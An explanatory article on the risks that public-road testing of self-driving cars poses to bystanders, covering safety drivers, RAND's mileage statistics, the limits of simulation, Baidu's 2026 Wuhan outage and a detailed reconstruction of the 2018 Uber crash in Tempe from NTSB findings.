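# Testing self-driving cars on public roads and the risk to bystanders

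## What is tested on public roads, and who is exposed?

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software meant to do the whole driving task within stated limits rather than assist a human driver. Companies have tested such cars on ordinary streets since the 2010s, mostly in the United States and China, at first with an employee in the driver's seat and later with nobody there. They use simulators and test tracks first, but some faults show up only in real traffic, where people cross between junctions, double-park and brake for no visible reason, so the people in that traffic share the risk of finding those faults.

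In early 2018, the ride-hailing company Uber ran its prototypes on an 11.2-mile loop through the centre of Tempe, Arizona. By March, the fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of N. Mill Avenue, one of the roads on the loop. On a day in June 2018, the city counted 66 people on foot and 12 on bicycles along about 500 feet of the avenue, though a musical event nearby probably raised the count.

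A bystander is anyone outside the test car whom it can hit, whether walking, cycling or driving. Uber had no practical way to ask bystanders whether they minded its tests. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

### From sensors to brakes

An automated driving system must repeat four steps many times a second: sense what is around the car, classify it, predict where it will go, and plan a path, including any braking needed. Developers draw the boundaries between these steps differently. Uber's 2018 system is a good example because the NTSB described it in unusual detail.

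**Sensing.** The car had one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, and this one had a range of a little over 100 metres in every direction. Radar does the same with radio waves, and here it reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam. The car also had a detailed map of kerbs, signals, signs and buildings, which the sensors had recorded while Uber's staff drove each route by hand beforehand. The software worked out the car's position mainly by matching lidar readings against this map.

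The software combined the sensor readings into objects, computed each object's speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or, if it was unknown, "other".

The software predicted several possible paths for each labelled object, based on the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong path, even when the sensors have detected the object correctly.

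**Planning and braking.** The software started with the mapped route and adjusted steering and speed, usually gently, when an object's predicted path crossed the car's. A hazard that appeared late required a harsher response, but Uber had capped the system's own braking at 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), although the car could brake at up to 1 g on a good surface.

At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Uber tested in Tempe, a car covers about 20 metres a second, so it reaches an object 100 metres ahead in five seconds. Stopping at the capped braking rate takes at least 29 metres, which leaves at most three and a half seconds for the software to detect, label, predict and plan, or for a human to notice that the software has gone wrong.

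A system's operating domain (in full, operational design domain) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers built it to handle. Uber's domain in the Tempe area covered mapped urban and rural roads, excluding highways, by day or night and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software could not start outside a mapped route, but the person in the car was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

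### Who has to watch the road

The engineers' association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021): no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). In everyday and regulatory use, "driver assistance" usually means Level 2, in which the system steers and brakes while a human must supervise at all times. The term has that meaning here.

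For bystanders, the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most because it determines who is responsible for watching the road. According to SAE's summary chart, as printed in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise". On the same chart, SAE (2021) states that Level 4 automation "will not require you to take over driving", though it works only under limited conditions. At Level 3 the system does the driving, but CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that it has to hand control back to a driver when it malfunctions or leaves its operating domain.

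The SAE levels describe the role that the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

A test car does not fit neatly into this scheme. Uber's system was meant to drive its route unaided, as a Level 4 system does, but nobody yet had grounds to trust it, so the company gave a human the duties of a Level 2 driver. This person, called the safety driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator"), sits in the test car and must watch the road and the system and take over when the system fails. Uber required the operator to keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and also to report unusual events on a tablet.

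A disengagement is when control passes from the system to a human, and either can start it. In Uber's car, the operator could take control by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the system sounded a warning and then disengaged. After a fault, it disengaged abruptly, and the sound came only as control passed.

A known weakness of relying on safety drivers is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it seldom fails. The NTSB found that it played a part in the Tempe crash. This is a problem for trials because every improvement in the software gives the safety driver less to do.

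### The stages of a trial

A trial usually starts in simulation, where a crash harms no one, and moves on to a closed course with real cars and dummy obstacles. Some companies now combine the two. IT之家's *效率提升 300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (2026) describes a proving ground near Chongqing where the carmaker Changan links a simulator to physical test equipment and uses an AI model to generate many high-risk situations. Changan claims that the system covers 80% of extreme conditions, but that figure depends on which conditions people thought to list.

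The system then moves to public roads with a safety driver, then to driverless testing, and finally to paid service. Driverless testing means testing on public roads with no human in the car who can take over at once. A document called a safety case is supposed to justify removing the safety driver. It gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

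One company can be at several stages at once. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi (self-driving taxi) service called Apollo Go. In July 2026 Baidu (2026) announced road tests with safety operators in the London borough of Brent, with public riders to follow from 2027 if regulators agree. In the same week it began driverless testing on Airport Island in Hong Kong. A company can also move through the stages quickly. Baidu (2026) reported in August that Apollo Go received a driverless testing permit in Dubai in January 2026 and was selling driverless rides there by March.

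Paid service ends the trial commercially, but technical testing continues because the cars keep meeting situations that did not arise in earlier stages, and engineers keep changing the software in response. Uber's operators tagged odd behaviour on a tablet, and its engineers regularly reviewed the camera recordings. After the Tempe crash, the company changed how the system predicted paths and how it braked. A robotaxi company can review problems and revise its software in the same way while carrying passengers.

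*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Straits Times article citing Chinese media, reports that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's streets on 31 March 2026. The cars were in ordinary service, in a city where Baidu had carried passengers without safety drivers for years. Local police blamed a system fault, but by September Baidu had published neither the cause nor the remedy. Whatever the fault was, the earlier stages of testing had either missed it or failed to get it fixed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports an industry insider's guess that a built-in safety check halted the cars. It compares the case with San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped where they were.

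When the cars returned to Wuhan, they seemed to be at an earlier stage of testing. From early July, residents filmed them on the streets again, some with safety drivers inside, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found that people could book rides again from August, but only in outlying districts, away from the busiest central roads.

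Testing self-driving cars differs from testing a new brake or tyre because the cars share software. The NTSB noted that the Uber test car that crashed ran the same system as all of the company's other Volvo test cars of that model. A software fault in one car is therefore present in all of them, so many can fail at about the same time, but a single update can fix them all.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

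The safety driver has agreed to the risk most clearly, by taking a paid job with training and written duties. Passengers agree too, though sometimes to less than one might think. In Dubai, customers can request a driverless Apollo Go car by booking the "Autonomous" option, but those who order an ordinary UberX may also be matched with one.

A robotaxi failure in Wuhan showed the risks to passengers. One passenger, whose account FintecDaily relays, said that the car stopped just after a turn and that the screen promised staff within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent and got out. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) mentions others stranded in fast-moving traffic, and 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* reports that the emergency call did not work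 properly in some cars.

김 also mentions rear-end collisions, which is compatible with the police statement that nobody was injured. The collisions would mean that the failure also affected drivers who had never booked a ride.

Test cars crash most often with other drivers. Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018, excluding the fatal crash, list 37 crashes and incidents with the automated system in control. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car was the striking vehicle in two. These counts do not establish that the human drivers were at fault. A test car can be hit from behind because it braked unexpectedly or because the other driver was inattentive, and the counts do not distinguish between the two.

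Pedestrians and cyclists encounter test cars less often than other drivers do, but have no vehicle to protect them in a crash. In the Tempe crash, the car's front end was damaged, the operator was unhurt and the pedestrian died. Neither pedestrians and cyclists nor other drivers agreed to the tests. At most, a public authority gave permission on their behalf, and in practice they can opt out only by staying off the road.

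### How many cars, and where

Waymo runs the largest service in the United States. It discloses little about its fleet, so most counts come from the press. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and cites a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of the year. Ten months earlier, the company's filings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had implied about 3,000, according to *Waymo* (Liberal.gr). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown of the fleet across 13 metropolitan areas. It lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets in the other areas.

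Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, but bystanders are exposed to the cars on those miles too.

Chinese figures are larger and harder to interpret. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Over 20,000 test licenses for intelligent connected vehicles issued in China*, cite an industry ministry official's figures of more than 20,000 test licences, 57,000 kilometres of open test roads and 220 million kilometres of testing. They attribute these totals to 2026 alone, but IT之家's *中国科协名誉主席万钢：预期 2030 年 L3 级自动驾驶渗透率将超过 35%* (2026) gives the same numbers as cumulative up to the middle of the year, which is far more plausible. Baidu (2026) stated with its quarterly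 results that Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres in automated mode by the end of October, 34 million of them in the third quarter, and had reached 30 cities worldwide. This one company's total exceeds the national one. Driving abroad accounts for some of the gap, and the ministry probably leaves out much of the paid service.

These fleets are tiny compared with the number of cars that have driver assistance. About 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 systems by August 2026, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026), and their drivers are still supposed to watch the road.

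Rides and kilometres measure exposure. The main federal record of harm in the United States comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The order dates from 2021, and its third amended version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a notice from the US Department of Transportation.

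## Why can a self-driving car not be proved safe before it reaches the road?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, explains that developers of self-driving cars depend on road tests because traffic is too varied and unpredictable to recreate in a laboratory. Air bags, by comparison, can be tested without going onto a public road. Engineers can define in advance the conditions in which an air bag has to work, so they can test it by inflating it at different temperatures and crashing cars in a laboratory. The report also calculates how many miles of test driving would show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. To show this for deaths, a fleet would have had to drive far more miles than any fleet of the time could before the cars went on sale.

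### The mileage calculation

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, average human drivers would cover a million miles without a death about 99 times in 100, so a test fleet that does the same has provided almost no evidence that its cars are safe.

Suppose that a fleet has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, the tester must make n so large that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death:

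(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

Human drivers in the United States have a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016 Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode since 2009.

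The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that figure applies only if there are no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail to avoid any deaths. A fleet twice as safe would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and one ten times as safe would have a 26% chance.

The formula also counts every mile equally in n, even though a mile driven past a school as children leave tests a system harder than a mile on an empty road.

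### How many people would die during the proof

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles. The average would be three whatever the human death rate per mile, F, because the required distance is 3 / F. Such a fleet would fail the test nineteen times out of twenty, and each failure would involve at least one death.

Human drivers covering the same distance would also cause three deaths on average, so testing may not add to total deaths. It adds to them if the test miles are extra traffic or if the system is worse than the drivers it replaces. A system three times as deadly as human drivers would cause its first death after about 31 million miles on average. A road trial can therefore expose a very bad system fairly early, but only through someone's death.

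Estimating a fleet's death rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is just as hard. If its true death rate were 20% lower, 5 billion miles of driving would give only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, and roughly 99 people would die during that driving. The distance grows as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

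Fleets have since grown so much that the years in these examples are out of date. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the first RAND figure. But it drove them on public roads, after it had decided that the cars were ready. The company calls this record "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

A large total also combines miles driven by different versions of the software. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software change can require fresh evidence. If an update changes how the car predicts where pedestrians will go, miles driven before the update are weaker evidence of how it behaves around them. A developer that wanted a clean 275 million miles for one version could not improve it during the test, even by fixing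 faults that the test revealed.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The US traffic death rate is now almost the same as the one RAND used. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, with 36,640 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the minimum is 272 million miles.

In between, however, the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national figure of 1.02 for January to June 2026. A fleet would have needed about 217 million miles without a death to match the drivers of 2021, but 294 million to match those of early 2026. The benchmark could therefore change during a test lasting several years.

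The result depends even more on place. NHTSA estimates that Arizona had 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and Massachusetts had 0.57. The same calculation gives 200 million miles for Arizona and about 526 million for Massachusetts. A state average also includes rural roads and motorways, so it may be the wrong comparison for a system that drives only on certain city streets.

The averages also include drunk drivers and motorcyclists, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 23 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car should be as safe as a sober driver in an ordinary car, the benchmark death rate is lower, and showing that the car meets it takes more test miles. The RAND calculation also treats the human rate as known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would raise the required mileage further.

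### Counting crashes instead of deaths

A fleet needs fewer miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers when the event measured is more common. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once per million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 3 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. RAND's rates for human drivers are 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the same test, a fleet would have to drive at least 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The 100-car fleet could drive the first distance in two months and the second in one.

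Those minimums again assume a perfect record. A company could drive enough miles to show a 20% improvement, but it would be slow. To have an 80% chance of success, the fleet would need 161 million miles for injuries (about seven years) and 65 million for crashes (about three years).

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argued for counting crashes because seat belts and air bags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal and will still do so in cars without drivers. This is a fair argument for people inside cars, but seat belts and air bags don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so for them a low crash rate is weaker evidence of a low death rate.

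Inferring deaths from crashes requires assuming a ratio between them. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but an automated system may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. For example, a system might avoid most low-speed bumps but occasionally fail to brake for a pedestrian, so that it has half as many crashes as human drivers but three times as many deaths. Over 10 million miles, it would look twice as safe on crash counts alone, with nine or ten crashes where human drivers would have 19, and there would be a 72% chance that nobody had died.

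The human crash rate is uncertain too, because many drivers never report minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true rate could be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about double the reported rate. A test fleet that records every minor crash will look worse than it is when compared with the reported rate. A comparison with the adjusted rate depends on how accurately unreported crashes have been estimated.

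### What earlier evidence can add

The mileage calculation assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before its first road mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply posted to the same mailing list in December 2025, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions first. Its author and colleagues instead ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence that people already had.

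As a simplified example, suppose a system is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly, and tests before it reaches the road have made engineers 90% sure it is half as deadly. After 100 million miles on the road without a death, they can be about 98% sure. If the earlier tests had left them only 50% sure, the same 100 million miles would make them 84% sure.

Good evidence from off the road can therefore replace a lot of driving, but its quality matters because the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence. An engineer who is wrongly 90% sure at the start will be wrongly 98% sure after the same clean run. The reply acknowledges that strong safety claims remain hard to prove even with this method.

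### What closed courses can test

On a closed course, engineers can send a dummy pedestrian in front of a car at a chosen moment, then repeat the test at another speed or after dark. The brakes, tyres and sensors are real, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. These tests are good for checking whether a car can handle a hazard the engineers have already identified, and whether a software fix has worked.

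Tests done before a self-driving car reaches the road cannot cover many of the situations it could meet there. If engineers describe a street scene by ten features, such as the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian's position, and allow ten settings for each, they have 10 billion combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, without a break, would take about 19,000 years. Developers therefore have to choose which situations to test, and they tend to choose hazards they know about.

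A dummy also moves only as programmed, whereas a real pedestrian may hesitate, turn back for a dropped bag, or wave the car on. Engineers can hire actors to do these things around a slow-moving car, but cannot reasonably ask them to step out in front of one that may not stop.

### What simulation can test

Simulation allows far more miles than road testing and puts no bystanders in danger. Waymo (2023) cited tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with tens of millions on public roads. A large computer system could simulate the 11 billion miles in the RAND calculation, but they would prove a car safe only if a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one.

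The simplest way to test new software before it reaches the road is to replay a recorded drive. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the new version and look at what it would have done. But the people in the recording cannot react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded cyclist still moves as before, and the camera images no longer match the car's position.

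In a closed-loop simulation, the computer updates the scene after each action the car takes. This solves the problem with replay, but developers now have to decide how the cyclist reacts. They can write rules for this or train a model on recordings of real traffic. Those recordings may mostly show people around human drivers, and people may behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

Most simulated miles would be uneventful, as most real miles are, so engineers make rare hazards more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once in 100,000 miles. Engineers can make this happen once in 100 simulated miles, which is 1,000 times as often, and then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This gives the right crash rate with far less computing, provided the engineers correctly estimated how often the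 hazard occurs on real roads. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated risk from this hazard is a third of the true risk.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues proposed a more active method, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature*. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, and testers can use it to search for situations in which a car fails. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this line of work as showing that learning methods can actively expose failures. But the search can reach only situations that the simulator can produce.

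A simulator cannot test a car against hazards that nobody has thought to include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of unusual hazard and that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It will then meet an unusual hazard every 10,000 miles on average, but a fleet that has driven a million test miles will have met only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Even if the engineers add all of these to the simulator and fix every fault they find, the cars will still meet a hazard missing from the simulator about every 11,000 miles.

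### How far simulation and reality disagree

Even when a simulator includes the right hazard, its result can be wrong in two ways. The system may fail only in simulation, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call a false alarm, and engineers then waste time on it. Or it may pass in simulation but would fail in reality, which they call false confidence. This leaves bystanders exposed to a fault that the developer believes is absent.

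Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors when they tested two driving systems with a small model car on indoor tracks. One system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them.

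They ran each system in pure simulation and in the real world, and also tried two mixtures. In one, a real car moved on a real track while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, known as mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. On an easy course, with obstacles on straight sections, both systems succeeded every time in every kind of test. Harder courses produced these failures:

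| System and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, same course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The lidar system would have passed a simulated test with a perfect score, but it failed half its real runs. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the lidar's detections, it succeeded in all eight real runs. The fault was therefore in perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

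Mixed reality came closest to the real results. It also has a safety advantage, because a real car can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data. But the experiment used few runs, a toy-sized car and stationary obstacles. It showed that simulation can mislead in either direction, but did not measure how often this happens for a full-sized car among moving people.

Newer simulators use machine learning to build scenes from recorded drives, and the images can look very real. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, caution that realistic images may not be enough. A neural network can respond differently to a real image and a synthetic one that look alike to a person. Better images may also have no effect on the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can determine whether it brakes in time.

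Of the 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 combined two or more of four kinds of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), and only three combined all four. Much of the field can therefore show that a simulator has improved in some respect, but offers less evidence about whether a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road. Running the simulation more often does not help, because every run repeats the same modelling errors. Agreement between two simulators is not enough either, since both may be wrong.

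A more promising approach is to measure how well an imperfect simulator predicts real results. The review describes one such method, Sim2Val, which compares real and simulated runs of the same situations and uses the relationship between them to improve an estimate of real performance. The more closely the two sets of results correlate, the fewer real runs are needed. In the standard statistical method behind Sim2Val, with plenty of simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real runs needed for a given precision by about four-fifths, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only a quarter.

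Checking a simulation against real driving works best for what engineers can measure on every run, such as how close the car came to another road user. It is much harder to do for deaths, because a developer cannot measure the correlation between simulated and real deaths until there have been real ones. Every comparison also needs a real run, either on a closed course or on a public road.

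## What did the car do in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the system did nothing to slow down for her until the last 0.2 seconds. The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the car was working as Uber had designed it when it hit her. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to catch the car's mistakes but was looking towards her phone.

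*The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019) identifies the pedestrian as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, she was crossing the northbound side of N. Mill Avenue from the central median, moving from the car's left to its right. The road was dry and had street lighting. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north. The median had signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path.

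The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was in the right-hand lane on its second lap of the test loop. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from data that the car had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
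| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left-hand lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left-hand lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left-hand lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
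| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel and so takes control |

The car slowed over the last few seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The system had planned the slowdown for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact. Because of a short communication delay, it is unclear whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact began before the operator took over. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

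Radar and lidar work in the dark, and they had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds by the time she became visible in the forward camera's video, only about two seconds before impact. Darkness therefore does not explain the failure. The software had her position but repeatedly misidentified her and wrongly predicted where she was going.

### Why the software predicted the wrong path

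Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It then couldn't work out the object's speed or direction, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

Between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software wrongly treated Herzberg as either a stationary object or a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the lane to the left of the car, and it switched between the two. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Her movement across the road was evidence of the danger, but the software discarded the record of that movement each time it gave her a new label.

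The lost history may be only part of the explanation. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle" and could build up a new history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left-hand lane. The assumption that bicycles follow their lane seems to have outweighed a second of sideways movement. This is an inference from the timeline, and the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many factors that its table leaves out.

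The second fault was that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* states that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report is less clear. One passage says the system did not label the victim a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, but according to the report's analysis, the system could identify pedestrians and did not account for them crossing in the middle of a block. On either reading, the software had difficulty with a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

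Uber could also have foreseen that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered real ones during tests. But Uber had not designed its software to anticipate jaywalkers. If it had sent one of those dummies across the path of a car in automated mode, away from any crosswalk, it might have discovered the fault before the crash.

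### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber capped the system's braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and limited how quickly the braking could change, known as "jerk", to 5 m/s² per second (5 m/s³). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency.

The system then held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. According to the NTSB, the system alerted her only when the second was over, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the alert came at the start.

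If the situation was still hazardous after one second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the unavoidable impact less severe.

These rules made hard braking unlikely in a real emergency. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the system was allowed to use, and after another second of driving towards the obstacle, the car would need even more. The software could brake to its limit only if something had changed during that second, such as the pedestrian speeding up, or if the first estimate had been wrong.

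The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, said that Uber had not enabled emergency braking at all while the computer was driving, in order to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior". It also said that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and that the braking threshold was 6.5 m/s². The final report revised both figures and explained when the system could brake.

Uber said it used the one-second delay because of false alarms. A system that brakes hard for every doubtful object will sometimes brake unnecessarily with another car behind it, and rear-end collisions were already the most common kind of crash in Uber's records.

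*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post on the crash, gives the example of a car that may mistake a ball of blowing leaves for a pedestrian. A developer can have the car brake whenever it is unsure, which makes the ride unpleasant, or have it brake for fewer things and accept that it will sometimes miss a real hazard.

Uber may also have turned off emergency braking partly for comfort. Citing employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the decision was partly meant to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018. The NTSB's final report gives only the explanation about false alarms.

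The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development. It criticised Uber for combining this delay with a design that did not brake to make a crash less severe, which left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

### Whether braking at 1.2 seconds could have prevented the crash

These calculations use the NTSB's measurements but are not its own. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, when the system recognised the emergency. It covered about 18.7 metres during the one-second suppression period and about 3.5 metres more before impact, so it was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began.

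The distance needed to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/2a. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which is about 9 m/s². At the system's own cap of 7 m/s², it needed more room:

- at 0.92 g: 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres
- at 7 m/s²: 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

If the car had immediately braked at full power, it could just have stopped in time, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have been too long. Braking at the cap would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 or 18 mph. Because a moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, the car would have hit her with about a fifth of the energy.

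Both results assume that braking reaches full strength at once, but the limit on jerk prevented this. Starting from no braking, the system needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking Uber permitted. The car would travel nearly 25 metres in that time, so it would have reached Herzberg before braking at that maximum. Stopping completely would have taken about 40 metres.

The car was already slowing by a little over 1 m/s² for the turn, which shortens the stopping distance to about 35 metres. Even without the suppression, a system that kept to both limits would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

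To stop short of Herzberg within its own braking limits, the system had to start braking about 42 metres away, a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment it was still predicting that she would travel along the next lane. It had detected her more than three seconds earlier, and a correct prediction in that time would have let it stop without emergency braking.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

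The Volvo came from the factory with a separate system, City Safety, that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision, and then brake automatically. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took over.

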